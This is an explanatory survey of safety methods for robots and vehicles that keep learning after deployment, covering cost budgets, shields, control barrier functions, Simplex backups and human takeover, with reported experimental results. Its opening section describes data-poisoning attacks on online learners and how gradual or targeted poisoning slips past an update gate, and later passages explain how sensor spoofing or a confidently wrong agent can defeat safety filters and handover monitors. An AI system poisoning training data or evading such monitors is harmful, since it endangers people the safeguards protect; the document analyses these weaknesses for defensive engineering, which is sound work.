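In a data poisoning attack, the attacker supplies misleading examples, and the system learns the wrong behaviour from them through ordinary training. The attacker has to do this before training ends if the system is frozen, but an online learner keeps training after deployment, so the attacker can watch how its behaviour changes and adjust the next attempt.

A small amount of false data can distort what an agent learns. Suppose a robot estimates a typical value by averaging 1,000 measurements. If 990 are honest and equal to 1, and an attacker supplies the other ten, all equal to 100, the average almost doubles, from 1 to 1.99. If the robot treats every measurement above 3 as 3, the average rises only to 1.02. But this limit also applies to honest measurements, so the robot will be slower to learn from a real flood or any other extreme event. Any agent that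 must adapt to new conditions has this problem, because false data and real surprises can look alike.

Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, demonstrated such an attack on a filter that learned from the mail it received. They sent it spam filled with ordinary words. When the filter trained on these messages, it learned to associate those words with spam and began to block legitimate mail. An attacker who controlled 1 per cent of the training messages could make the filter useless.

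The researchers also tested a defence. Before accepting a message for training, they trained the filter with and without it and compared the results on mail they had already labelled. They rejected the message if it made the filter noticeably worse. In their tests, this separated the attack messages from ordinary spam. The defence failed against a narrower attack, which aimed to block one particular future message, because the damage didn't appear in the mail used for the comparison.

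An update gate for a robot also fails to detect backdoors. The defence requires retraining the model twice for each new example. This is easy for a small spam filter but would be impractical for a robot's large neural network, so engineers would probably have to test data in batches. One poisoned example could then go unnoticed among thousands of legitimate ones.

An attacker can also work gradually enough that no single example looks unusual. If people trust the robot and rarely watch it, they are less likely to notice that it passes a little closer to pedestrians each week.

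## Limits on what the system may do while it learns

A fixed minimum distance from pedestrians would stop a delivery robot from moving closer than that, whatever data it learned from. Some limits on a learning agent restrict only the average harm its policy does, while others block particular actions from the first day of learning. The stronger limits require designers to know more about the world in advance.

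### A budget for expected cost

A *constrained Markov decision process* gives each step a cost c as well as a reward r. The cost might be 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. The agent looks for the policy that earns the most reward while keeping its expected cost within a budget d:

maximise E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

subject to E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ d

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) point out in *Constrained Policy Optimization* that stating constraints can be easier than designing a single reward that produces the right behaviour. Suppose a delivery robot loses 100 points for each collision and gains 10 for each delivery. One more collision then raises its score if it allows eleven more deliveries. If a constraint instead limits the expected number of collisions, extra deliveries can't make up for exceeding that limit.

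The limit applies to an average, so it permits individual violations. Suppose the budget is 0.01 collisions per trip, ignoring the discount. The robot may collide 100 times in 10,000 trips. If one trip in 50 takes place in heavy rain, it may collide on half of those, provided it never collides in other weather. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) criticises cost budgets because they can permit rare but catastrophic failures.

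The budget also applies to the agent's final policy, and the agent may exceed it during training. Early in training, the agent has to estimate which actions are costly. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) finds that underestimated costs, the counterpart of inflated value estimates in Q-learning, are a key reason why such agents often break their limits during training. The paper's method records unsafe states and adds an extra cost near them. This greatly reduced violations in its experiments, but the agent has to reach an unsafe state before it can record it.

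A common training method subtracts λ × cost from the reward. It raises λ while the policy exceeds the cost limit and lowers it afterwards, so the correction comes after the violations. *CSPO* (2026) notes that these updates can overshoot and make the policy swing back and forth across the limit.

Achiam and colleagues instead restrict how far the policy can move in one update. They prove that its expected cost afterwards is at most

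d + √(2δ) × γ × ε / (1 − γ)²

Here δ limits the size of the update, and ε is the most that following the new policy for one step would change the expected future cost in any state. With γ at 0.99, δ at 0.01 and ε at 0.1, the bound adds about 140 to the budget. If no step can cost more than 1, the total discounted cost can't exceed 100, so here the bound excludes nothing. Achiam and colleagues also derive an update that would stay within the budget every time, but its steps would be too small to be practical.

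### From averages to every step

A *chance constraint* limits the probability of entering an unsafe state at any point in a trip, for example to 1 per cent. According to *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024), such constraints are hard to solve directly, so researchers often limit the expected number of unsafe steps instead. That number is never smaller than the probability. If a robot averages 0.01 steps per trip in the road, it enters the road on at most 1 per cent of trips.

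*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a version of this idea to turn a chance constraint into a cost budget. Each step adds a small credit, and each unsafe step subtracts 1. The credits over a whole trip add up to the permitted probability, so a policy that at least breaks even satisfies the constraint. Discounting loosens the guarantee slightly unless engineers tighten the budget.

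The conversion excludes some acceptable policies. A robot that slips into the road on 0.5 per cent of trips and stays there for ten steps each time meets the 1 per cent limit, but it averages 0.05 unsafe steps per trip, five times the 0.01 that the conversion allows.

A 1 per cent risk per trip adds up over many trips, so the strictest constraints that Wachi and colleagues describe require the agent to be safe at every step with probability 1. Shields and control barrier functions are the two best-known ways to attempt this. Both are safety filters, which check each proposed action and replace it if it is unsafe. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites both as formal methods for limiting what a robot can do.

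### Shields

A shield enforces rules that designers write in a formal logic. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) uses temporal logic, which can express "always" and "at the next step". In one of its examples, an agent must learn to save energy while controlling the valve of a 100-litre hot-water tank. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in per second when the valve is open, and between 0 and 1 litre per second flows out at all times. The rules are that the tank must never overflow or run dry, and that the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds to limit wear.

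The shield has to account for what could happen after an action. If the valve opens at 94 litres, as much as 6 litres can flow in before it is allowed to close again, which would fill the tank, so the shield blocks opening above 93 litres. A program works out such limits by treating the problem as a game in which the environment always makes the worst move that the designers' model allows. The program finds every state from which the system can stay safe whatever the environment does, and the shield blocks any action that might lead out of those states. The shield can either give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from or replace an unsafe choice afterwards.

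The shield doesn't rely on the agent's judgement, so the guarantee holds however badly the agent has learned, as long as the tank behaves as modelled. The shield only has to work in environments that fit the model, so in the game the system wins if the environment makes a move the model doesn't allow. If a faulty valve let in 3 litres a second, opening it at 93 litres could add 9 litres and flood the room.

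Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, acknowledge that designers seldom know the relevant dynamics. Their shield guards against the worst case in a set of possible transition probabilities, which it can learn from samples. This is a good way to handle limited data about a stable environment, but it doesn't help if the environment changes after the agent has collected the samples.

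### Control barrier functions

Shields in this original form need a simplified model with a finite number of states. Control barrier functions work directly with continuous quantities such as speed and distance. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, define the safe set through a function h(x) of the state x, which is zero or more when the state is safe and negative otherwise. The filter allows only actions that satisfy

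rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

where α is a positive number. (Ames and colleagues allow more general functions of h on the right.) The margin h can shrink, but only in proportion to what is left of it, so it can approach zero without crossing it. If the agent's proposed action breaks the condition, the filter applies the closest action that meets it.

In one of their examples, the filter keeps a car at a safe distance from the car ahead. The margin h is the gap minus a minimum time gap multiplied by the car's speed. Suppose the gap is 50 metres, the minimum time gap is 2 seconds and the car is travelling at 20 m/s. The margin is then 50 − 40 = 10 metres. With α at 0.5 per second, it may shrink by at most 5 metres per second. If the car ahead is travelling at 15 m/s, the gap is already closing at that rate. The filter would therefore reduce a proposed acceleration of 1 m/s² to zero, but it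 would not limit braking.

That margin ignores how hard the car can brake. Ames and colleagues also describe a way to build a barrier from an emergency manoeuvre: predict what would happen if the car braked hard from now on, and use the smallest clearance it would have along the way. For a stationary obstacle at distance D, a car at speed v that can brake at b has the margin

h = D − v² / 2b

### A braking filter on a slippery road

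A car travelling at 20 m/s that can brake at 5 m/s² needs 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop, ignoring any delay before the brakes take effect. On a slippery road where it can brake at only 2.5 m/s², it needs 80 metres.

Suppose the filter still uses the old figure and the car is 50 metres from an obstacle. The filter calculates a margin of 10 metres and lets the car keep its speed. The true margin is −30 metres, so braking can no longer prevent a crash. Even if the car braked as hard as it could from that moment, it would hit the obstacle at about 12 m/s. If it waited until the filter intervened at 40 metres, it would hit at about 14 m/s, or 32 mph.

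The mathematics is correct, but the guarantee applies to a car with better grip than this one. This is a serious weakness for agents that learn after deployment, because novel situations put the model in doubt. Learning the correct figure during the emergency would be too late, because the car had to start braking 80 metres from the obstacle and the filter didn't require it to until 40 metres.

Designers could assume that the car can always brake at 2.5 m/s². If the car could see only 50 metres ahead, this assumption would limit it to about 16 m/s instead of 22 m/s, even on a dry road. On ice that allowed only 1 m/s², 16 m/s would still be too fast.

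The filter can recover from some small errors. Ames and colleagues note that if noise or modelling errors push the system out of the safe set, the barrier condition drives it back. This helps a car that has drifted slightly over a lane marking, but not one that has already hit something. An earlier paper, *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016), gives conditions under which a disturbed system stays inside a relaxed version of the safe set. If designers know how large the disturbances can be, they can compensate by drawing the original boundary further from danger.

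### SOAR-Flow

A filter can correct a learning agent's unsafe actions indefinitely without the agent learning to avoid them. SOAR-Flow, a driving system described in *Beyond Safe Execution* (Li, Wang and colleagues, October 2026), uses the filter's corrections to teach the policy.

The policy first learns from recorded driving. At each step it proposes a nearby point for the car to head towards. The filter predicts the car's path towards that point over the next several steps and checks the barrier condition at each one. It also checks that the path ends where a backup controller could keep the car safe. If the proposal fails, the filter looks for one that passes, such as a point that would take the car around an obstacle. The car carries out only the first command before the filter checks again.

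The system stores both the action the policy proposed and the action executed after any correction by the filter. It assigns the reward to the executed action, because the proposed one may never have been carried out. Where the two differ, training moves the policy towards the corrected action. A separate network predicts how often the filter will have to intervene later, and training penalises choices that lead to more interventions. This can steer the policy away from a bad position or speed some time before a correction is needed. As the predicted need for corrections falls, the system gives this guidance less weight, so reward has more influence on what the policy learns. The filter stays on during training.

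In simulation, Li and colleagues trained each policy for a million steps on 20 road layouts and averaged the results over five runs. They counted a trip as a safe success if the vehicle arrived without colliding, leaving the road or committing any other safety violation. They switched the filter off for the learned policies when measuring safe success and kept it on when measuring the correction rate.

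| Method | Reward | Safe success | Safety cost during training | Actions corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed controller with barrier functions | 350.0 | 100% | – | – |
| Frozen policy copied from recordings | 309.1 | 70% | – | 3.33% |
| Learning from reward alone | 278.2 | 42% | 18.22 | 37.11% |
| SOAR-Flow without learning from corrections | 335.8 | 86.4% | 2.26 | 4.98% |
| SOAR-Flow without predicting interventions | 341.6 | 91.6% | 1.32 | 1.98% |
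| SOAR-Flow | 352.3 | 100% | 0.18 | 0.72% |

Learning from corrections had the largest effect on how often the policy needed them. The policy that learned from reward alone did worse than the frozen one, even though a filter protected it during training. SOAR-Flow's safety cost during training was small but above zero, so the filter did not prevent every violation. SOAR-Flow also did barely better than the fixed controller, which did not learn. The tests used the same 20 layouts as the online training, so they provide little evidence about performance in new situations.

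The tests on a real ground vehicle were more demanding. A human driver recorded 24 demonstrations of passing between obstacles, half on each side. The vehicle then had two tasks: to get past the obstacles with one side blocked, and to drive a figure of eight around two obstacles. Each method had 20 trials per task. With one side blocked, SOAR-Flow succeeded in every trial and the frozen policy in 85 per cent. The filter corrected 0.68 per cent of SOAR-Flow's actions, compared with 4.31 per cent of the frozen policy's. SOAR-Flow completed the figure of eight in 15.4 seconds on average, 1.4 seconds faster than the fixed controller, while keeping slightly further from the obstacles.

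Finally, the researchers froze the policy and tested it on a sharp bend with two obstacles, which it had never encountered. It succeeded in 19 of 20 trials, compared with 17 for the fixed controller and 11 for the policy copied from recordings. The difference between 19 and 17 could easily be due to chance. It is more telling that the fixed controller hit an obstacle in at least one of its failures, despite its barrier functions.

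### What SOAR-Flow's safety bound allows

Li and colleagues prove a bound on the safety margin. Suppose the filter requires the margin at the next step to be at least ρ times the present one, and the real margin falls short of that by at most ε. After t steps the margin is at least

ρᵗ × h₀ − ε × (1 − ρᵗ) / (1 − ρ)

where h₀ is the margin at the start. If the model is perfect, ε is zero and the margin never becomes negative. But take ρ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1. The first term shrinks towards zero, while the second grows towards 0.1 / 0.1 = 1. The bound therefore allows the margin to fall towards −1. If the car starts with a margin of 1, the guarantee fails at the seventh step, when the lower limit drops to about −0.04.

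This is the worst case, in which every error is as large as possible and in the same direction. Errors from random sensor noise rarely follow this pattern, but errors from a slippery road do. In the braking example, a car checking its margin ten times a second would lose about 1 metre of margin per step when it first braked, because its actual deceleration is half the value used in the filter. With ρ at 0.9 and an error of 1 metre per step, the bound allows the margin to fall towards −10 metres.

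If designers know ε, they can keep an extra margin of ε / (1 − ρ), which is 1 in the first calculation. The proof also assumes that the filter can always find a safe action, but a car that meets black ice may have none. The proof does not cover the time between the filter's checks.

### AutoSafe

SOAR-Flow leaves a proposal alone until it fails a check. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, describe a system called AutoSafe that intervenes gradually. It blends the learned policy's action with that of a safe controller:

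executed action = (1 − λ) × learned action + λ × safe action

The weight λ is 0 well inside the safe region and rises to 1 at the boundary, where the safe controller has full control. AutoSafe learns how sharply λ should rise. Halfway to the boundary, the safe controller has 38 per cent of the influence with one setting and 8 per cent with a sharper one. Blending also reduces exploration near danger, because it scales down the random part of the learned action.

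Cao and colleagues compared AutoSafe with other methods on four simulated tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, controlling blood glucose, flying a quadrotor and walking a four-legged robot over rough ground. The table gives the reward and, in brackets, the number of safety violations, both averaged over five runs.

| Method | Cart and pole | Glucose | Quadrotor | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
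| No safety measures | 478.6 (74) | −155.0 (24) | 0.6 (2,437) | 601.5 (1,896) |
| Cost penalty with adjustable λ | 474.9 (99) | −192.6 (24) | 0.0 (262,756) | 17.9 (17,825) |
| Control barrier function | 448.2 (44) | −143.4 (13) | 132.4 (877) | 12.9 (17,502) |
| Abrupt switch to the safe controller | 384.5 (0) | −124.0 (0) | 17.5 (50) | 1,880.5 (0.2) |
| AutoSafe | 477.7 (0) | −131.2 (0) | 740.8 (0) | 2,015.2 (0) |

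AutoSafe had no violations on any task. Its clearest advantage was on the quadrotor, where every other method earned far less reward. The abrupt switch earned slightly more than AutoSafe on glucose, and on the four-legged robot the gap between the two was well within the variation between runs. The cost penalty led to more violations than using no safety measures on three of the four tasks. The filter with a control barrier function had thousands of violations on the hardest task, so the version tested can't have met the conditions for the theory's safety guarantee.

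The researchers also trained AutoSafe on a physical cart and pole on a rail, a much simpler setting than a street. A small on-board computer issued 50 commands a second. Over three runs, the system stayed safe and improved, and the safe controller's share of the action fell.

Blending two safe actions can produce a dangerous one. If the learned policy steers left around a pedestrian and the safe controller steers right, an equal blend goes straight ahead. AutoSafe hands full control to the safe controller when its monitor detects an imminent violation, but this helps only if there is still room to steer. The monitor and the safe controller also depend on a model of the system's dynamics, which Cao and colleagues list as a limitation. On the slippery road, a monitor that overestimated the grip would raise λ too late.

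### Whether filters get in the way of learning

An agent learns by comparing the results of different actions. If a filter replaces ten different proposed actions with the same emergency stop, the agent can't tell which was closest to being acceptable. Cao and colleagues demonstrated this problem by giving the learned policy and the safe controller different aims. The safe controller kept a cart at the centre of its track, while the policy had to hold it 10 or 20 centimetres from the centre. With abrupt switching between the two, interventions became rarer at first but stopped declining after about 20,000 steps, and errors in the value estimates rose sharply. The policy kept improving when the two were blended.

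Oh and colleagues reply that a filter doesn't have to reduce the performance an agent eventually reaches. Their theorem concerns a perfect filter, which blocks only actions that could take the agent out of the largest region where it can stay safe forever. An agent that trains with such a filter, and keeps it afterwards, can eventually do as well as the best policy that never fails, because the filter removes only actions that no safe policy could use.

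Tests of the idea used a simulated car with two tasks, driving to a goal and circling quickly inside a square wall. One filter simulated each proposed action to check that the car could still stop safely. It allowed no violations in five training runs per task, and the final reward was at least as high as that of the unfiltered agents. The agent also learned the circling task faster, probably because it spent less time hitting the wall. A second filter, which relied on a neural network's estimate of safety, allowed some violations, but fewer than occurred with either unfiltered method.

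The two papers are compatible. Cao and colleagues studied a cautious fallback that conflicted with the task over a limited training period, while the theorem covers a filter that is never more cautious than necessary and does not address how long learning takes. The theorem also assumes that the consequences of actions never change. If they do, the filter needs recalculating, and an agent learning on the road may not know when they have changed. An overcautious filter can also stay overcautious, because it keeps the agent from trying the blocked actions and finding out that they are safe.

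### Dependence on the filter

A policy trained behind a shield, which replaces unsafe actions with safe ones, may never learn to act safely without it. Alshiekh and colleagues discuss two ways to train the agent when the shield replaces an action it proposed. One is to penalise the proposed action, which discourages such proposals but doesn't guarantee that the final policy avoids them. The other is to credit the proposed action with the reward from the safe replacement. Nothing then discourages a robot from repeatedly proposing to drive off the kerb. They conclude that the shield has to stay on after training in both cases.

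SOAR-Flow is the best evidence that training can reduce this dependence, since its policy drove safely with the filter off in every reported trial except one on the unfamiliar bend. But removing the filter on this evidence would be unsafe, because 20 successes out of 20 are still compatible with a failure rate of almost 14 per cent. When the filter was on, it corrected 0.68 per cent of the policy's decisions. At ten decisions a second, that is about one correction every 15 seconds, and any of them might have prevented a collision.

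It is acceptable for the policy to depend on the filter if the filter is reliable. The danger is greater if both can fail together. Feng and colleagues warn that an attacker can fool a robot's lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses, so that it misses obstacles. If the policy and the filter both rely on that sensor, the policy will steer the robot into the obstacle and the filter will not block the action. A separate sensor for the filter would reduce this risk. Engineers also need to test the filter deliberately, because when the policy rarely needs correcting, they have few chances to notice that the filter has stopped working.

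### Hazards nobody specified

A filter protects only against the failures its designers defined. The theorem by Oh and colleagues assumes a known set of failure states, and a shield enforces written rules. A filter that blocked only predicted collisions would have let Waymo's cars drive into closed freeway lanes, because the lanes were often clear.

People can often write a rule for a hazard once they know about it. For example, "While the school bus's stop arm is out, stay stopped" is easy to express in temporal logic. Enforcing it is harder because the car has to recognise the stop arm. If the filter that applies the rule receives a wrong description of the scene, it can let the car move while the arm is out.

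Designers can partly cover unknown hazards with broad limits on speed, force or the area where a robot may go. They can also make the filter widen its margins, or call for another controller or a person, when uncertainty estimates rise. Limiting a delivery robot to walking pace makes a collision less harmful whether or not anyone foresaw its cause, but it would not stop the robot from parking across a wheelchair ramp.

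## Handing control to a person or a backup controller

A safety filter corrects single actions and otherwise leaves the learning agent in charge. Designers can also have the agent temporarily hand control to a person or another controller. They then have to decide when the handover should happen, who or what should take over, and what the agent should learn from it.

### A robot with two agents

*Cognitively-Grounded On-Device Runtime Learning for Ground Robots in Unknown Physical Environments* (Cai, Mao and Lebiere, 2026) describes such a system, CogRun, built for a four-legged robot that learns while it walks through a forest. CogRun runs two controllers in parallel. The Learning-Agent is a neural network that keeps training during the walk, and the Rational-Agent is conventional software that plans collision-free paths and never learns. A Coordinator checks whether the robot is in the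 *safe set*, the states in which the designers let the network act. In the forest, the robot had to be at least 1.2 metres from any obstacle, with its body 15 to 45 centimetres above the ground. If the robot leaves the safe set, the Rational-Agent takes over from the Learning-Agent until the robot is back inside.

This rule takes effect only after the robot has left the set, so the set has to end well short of danger. For example, a robot 1.1 metres from a tree still has room to turn. The backup also has to be quick. It calculates 200 actions a second, compared with the learner's 20, and runs on a separate processor so that a slow training step can't delay it.

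The Learning-Agent loses reward whenever it triggers the backup. The Rational-Agent's actions go into a separate memory, and every round of training draws on both this memory and the Learning-Agent's own experience. Rescues are rare, so in a shared memory they could get lost among thousands of ordinary steps.

On a stony path, the robot completed 19 of 20 consecutive trips while learning, without a fall or a collision. Two earlier systems that also pair a learner with a backup completed ten trips each. One had nine falls or collisions, and the other had ten. Twenty trips are too few to establish that the robot's accident rate is low, but the difference from the earlier systems is too large to be luck.

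### The Simplex architecture

CogRun follows a design called Simplex, in which a monitor chooses between an unverified high-performance controller and a simple, safe one. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first proposed Simplex for testing complex new controllers on safety-critical systems and for updating control software while a system runs. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) applies the same principle to learned controllers, with a backup that is deliberately made less capable so that it is easier to analyse and predict.

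In *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019), the monitor switches to the backup controller when the main controller's next action would lead to an *unrecoverable* state, one from which the backup cannot keep the system safe. Unlike CogRun's Coordinator, it therefore acts before the system crosses the boundary.

One example is a simulated rover whose backup controller starts by braking. At its top speed of 0.8 m/s, braking at 1.6 m/s², the rover needs 0.2 metres to stop. The designers add a gap of 0.2 metres and another 0.01 metres for sensor blind spots, so at top speed a state is recoverable only if the nearest obstacle is at least 0.41 metres away. The network gets control back at 0.81 metres. With a single limit for both decisions, control could switch between the network and the backup several times a second.

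In the original Simplex design, the main controller stayed switched off until a person re-enabled it. Phan and colleagues instead retrain it while the backup is in control. They compared two ways for an agent balancing a simulated pendulum to learn from a blocked action. One method trained the agent on the backup's safe action as if the agent had chosen it. After a million steps, these agents proposed an unrecoverable action in all 1,000 test runs. The other method trained the agent on its own blocked action with a large penalty attached, and these agents proposed none in 1,000 runs. An agent that sees only the safe replacement gets no evidence that its own proposal was bad. CogRun avoids this problem by storing the backup's rescue and also penalising the agent for triggering it.

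While the backup drove the rover, Phan and colleagues simulated one step of what the network would have done. Over 10,000 runs, 456 handovers produced about 71,000 updates. The researchers then tested the network without the backup from 1,000 starting points. It proposed an unrecoverable action in 8 runs, down from 100, and reached the target in 970, up from 865. Three million further steps of ordinary training helped less, probably because handovers concentrate the learning on situations the network handles badly. The method needs a model accurate enough to predict the result of an action the rover didn't take.

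### How SAGE decides to hand over

CogRun and the rover switch at a boundary that designers drew in advance. SAGE, the driving system by Hu and colleagues, estimates the danger itself. Its fear signal is a weighted average of the predicted chance of a safety violation, such as a collision, and the uncertainty of the networks that make the prediction:

fear = β × predicted chance of a violation + (1 − β) × uncertainty

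The weight β lies between 0 and 1. SAGE can also apply the formula to a predicted path several steps long, to pick up dangers that take time to develop. (Its uncertainty term mostly measures randomness rather than lack of knowledge, which weakens it in unfamiliar conditions.)

SAGE then sets the level of fear it will tolerate:

tolerated fear = highest level − ρ × (highest level − lowest level)

Here ρ runs from 0 to 1 and rises with recent errors in predicting the next state. Suppose β is 0.6, the predicted chance of a violation is 0.2 and the uncertainty is 0.5. Fear is then 0.12 + 0.20 = 0.32. Suppose also that the tolerated level can range from 0.2 to 0.6. If recent predictions were good and ρ is 0.25, SAGE sets the tolerated level at 0.5 and the agent keeps driving. If they were poor and ρ is 0.8, SAGE sets it at 0.28 and an expert takes over. The expert keeps control for a short period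 even if fear drops at once, which prevents rapid switching.

Takeovers become training examples. SAGE moves the policy towards the expert's action with a weight of

exp(estimated value of the expert's action − estimated value of the agent's action)

If the expert's action seems two points better, the weight is about 7.4, and if it seems two points worse, the weight is about 0.14. This prevents the agent from copying poor advice. But the weight depends on the agent's own value estimates, which are least reliable in unfamiliar situations. An agent that badly overrates its own action will largely ignore the expert's correction.

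### SAGE's experts and results

"Expert" meant something different in each of the four tests.

| Test | Expert |
|---|---|
| Switch to a new simulated route | Policy already trained on that route |
| Traffic scenes from Waymo's recordings | Separately trained policy |
| Pedestrian hidden by a parked truck (simulated) | Policy trained on human driving and corrections |
| Small wheeled robot indoors | Not identified |

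In the route test, the agent attempted one route 1,000 times, then a second route 500 times, with ambulances and other special vehicles added on the second. After the switch, its success rate fell less than with two comparison methods and recovered faster. Takeovers became more frequent at first and then declined. The second route was new to the agent but not to its expert, so the test leaves out the hardest part of a novel situation, finding someone who knows what to do.

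Hu and colleagues also made versions of the Waymo scenes in which other vehicles behaved more dangerously, for example by cutting in. On 100 scenes held back from training, SAGE collided in 8.8 per cent of normal runs and 13.2 per cent of dangerous ones. SAC, a standard learning algorithm, collided in 21.2 and 43.8 per cent. The fairest comparison is probably with FNI-RL, which also learns to predict danger and collided in 12.4 and 29.0 per cent. The results don't include a score for the expert, so it is unclear how much of SAGE's advantage came from learning from a good expert.

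In the hidden-pedestrian test, a standard agent still collided after long training. SAGE collided early on, then learned to keep a longer time to collision and to drive more smoothly.

The physical robot made 20 trials in each of four layouts. HG-DAgger, one of the comparison methods, learns from corrections from a person who decides when to step in. TEB is a classical path planner that does not learn.

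| Successes out of 20 | Narrow gap | Large barrier | Obstacle crossing the path | Obstacle cutting in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| HG-DAgger | 20 | 17 | 16 | 17 |
| TEB | 20 | 20 | 8 | 10 |
| SAC | 13 | 12 | 11 | 11 |

The robot also improved on its expert. When an obstacle crossed its path, the expert usually stopped abruptly, but after several rounds of practice the agent learned to pass behind the obstacle. These are good results, but the robot was slow and the researchers had copied the layouts exactly in simulation. It travelled at about 0.4 m/s and chose a new command ten times a second, so it moved only about 4 centimetres between decisions.

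### Learning from human corrections

Several groups have improved physical robots by letting people take over when something goes wrong. Some of these robots learn while they work, and others only between rounds of work.

*Training in Deployment* (Gu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-armed robot that keeps learning while it works. A person watches it and can take over in the middle of a task, then hand control back without restarting. The system labels each stretch of movement as the person's or the robot's. The network learns to produce both kinds, and the researchers always request the human kind when the robot is working. After every five successful attempts, the system releases a new version of the network, which the robot adopts before its next attempt. On a task that involved inserting a screwdriver bit into a holder, the person was in control for 3.7 per cent of the recorded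 time. The robot had already trained on human demonstrations of each task, and learning at work then took less than an hour per task.

Gu and colleagues also ran a version in which the robot kept its original policy throughout the session and trained only afterwards, with the same amount of training. In 20 final trials on each of four tasks, the robot that had learned during work completed two more trials on one task, one more on each of two others, and the same number on the fourth. Differences this small could easily be chance. Learning during work made improvements available sooner, but there is little sign that it made the robot better in the end. In a dangerous job, waiting until the end of a shift to train the robot would leave time to test the new version, apparently with little loss in final performance.

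Wang and colleagues' fleet, which also learned during work, reached an average success rate of 95 per cent.

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, retrained their robots between rounds. In one task, taken from a factory, the robot had to fold a cardboard box, label it and stack it. In each round, the robot made 600 attempts alone and 360 in which a person could step in. The number of boxes completed per hour fell after the first round but had doubled after the second. The robot then succeeded about 90 per cent of the time at both folding and labelling. The researchers started every round of training from the original general-purpose model rather than the latest version, which they found useful for avoiding drift.

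They acknowledge that taking over disrupts the task, that even experts' corrections vary in quality, and that corrections don't teach subtle things such as working faster. Their training still treats every correction as good. A robot folding T-shirts became 50 per cent more productive over two rounds without any corrections. The 96 robots in *Learning from Fleet Experience* also improved without further expert corrections.

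Corrections are most valuable for large mistakes that a robot can't safely discover by itself. But Gu and colleagues discard every failed attempt, including failures that a person tried to prevent but couldn't. On a road, those would be the most important cases to learn from. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that discarding failures may bias the data.

### When the agent doesn't notice that it needs help

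A handover that depends on the agent's own judgement fails if the agent is confidently wrong. For example, SAGE wouldn't call an expert when entering a closed, empty motorway lane if its networks accurately predicted the next few seconds and predicted no collision. Its training may add to the problem by teaching the policy to choose actions with low fear, which favours safe actions but also actions whose danger the networks underestimate. The theoretical algorithms that ask a mentor avoid some of these failures by also asking at random times.

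A boundary based on measured distance is harder for a policy to exploit, but it covers only what the designers measured. CogRun's one failed trip ended in what Cai and colleagues call a dead zone, a place the robot can reach but can't cope with. Its safe set specified body height and distance to obstacles, and neither describes that kind of place.

The number of handovers can also mislead. The robots in *ARMADA* (2025) detect their own failures and call a person. After two rounds of retraining, the rate of human intervention had fallen by 23.3 percentage points, compared with 8.8 points for an earlier system. The rate would fall if the robots failed less often, but also if they detected fewer of their failures. Only a separate count of failures can distinguish the two.

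### When the person can't take over in time

In conditionally automated driving, the car drives itself and the driver may do something else, but has to take over on request. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) notes that many experiments give drivers seven seconds to take over. In that time, a car covers about 220 metres at 70 mph and 125 metres at 40 mph. A car that is travelling at 40 mph when it first detects floodwater 100 metres ahead therefore can't give seven seconds' warning unless it also slows down.

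No fixed warning time suits every driver. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a systematic review, finds that the time people need varies widely with the driver and the situation, and that outcomes get worse when the warning is unnecessarily long. Both papers propose predicting how long the current driver will need and adding a buffer. If the system predicts that a driver who is reading will need six seconds and adds three, it must request a takeover nine seconds ahead. The car must also have detected the problem by then, and better predictions about drivers don't help with that. When a pedestrian steps out from behind a truck, there is no time for a human takeover, and only an automatic backup can respond.

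Drivers who have stopped watching because the system usually works will need more of that time. Remote supervisors may also be needed by several robots at once. Suppose each robot needs a person 3.7 per cent of the time, as in the screwdriver task. One supervisor could in principle serve 27 robots, since 1 / 0.037 is about 27. But if requests arrive independently, two or more robots will need help simultaneously about 26 per cent of the time. With ten robots, this falls to 5 per cent. A power cut or a storm can make many robots need help at once, so an operator has to plan for the worst hour.

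### When the backup is no better

Replacing the agent helps only if the replacement can handle the situation. In the robot tests, the classical planner succeeded in all 40 trials with fixed obstacles, so it would have been an excellent backup in those conditions. With moving obstacles, it succeeded in 18 of 40 trials, fewer than SAC. A company that verified the planner only with fixed obstacles, then used it as a backup among moving ones, would have replaced SAC with a less reliable controller.

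A verified backup controller can still fail, because verification relies on a model of the world that may be wrong. A braking backup that assumes good grip fails on ice, as does a safety filter that makes the same assumption. A remote operator who sees a flooded road through the car's own cameras may judge its depth no better than the agent does.

Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) prove in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that checks made while the system runs can replace advance verification of the backup controller. Designers can therefore use a more capable backup that nobody could verify in advance. In one case study, neural network controllers kept groups of F-16 aircraft from colliding even though they sometimes issued unsafe commands. The checks still rely on predictions of what the aircraft will do, so an unexpected change in the dynamics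 could make them fail too.

Some backups protect against only one kind of harm. Phan and colleagues also simulated an artificial pancreas, which gives insulin to people with diabetes. The system can't remove insulin after an overdose, so the most the backup can do is switch off the pump. This prevents dangerously low blood sugar if done early enough, but it doesn't treat high blood sugar and would cause it if the pump stayed off too long.

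### Coming to a safe stop

Stopping is the simplest backup for a vehicle, and it requires little understanding of the new situation. It suits the delivery robot well. If the robot stops before it asks for help, how long a person takes to take over hardly matters, unless it stopped on a crossing or a wheelchair ramp.

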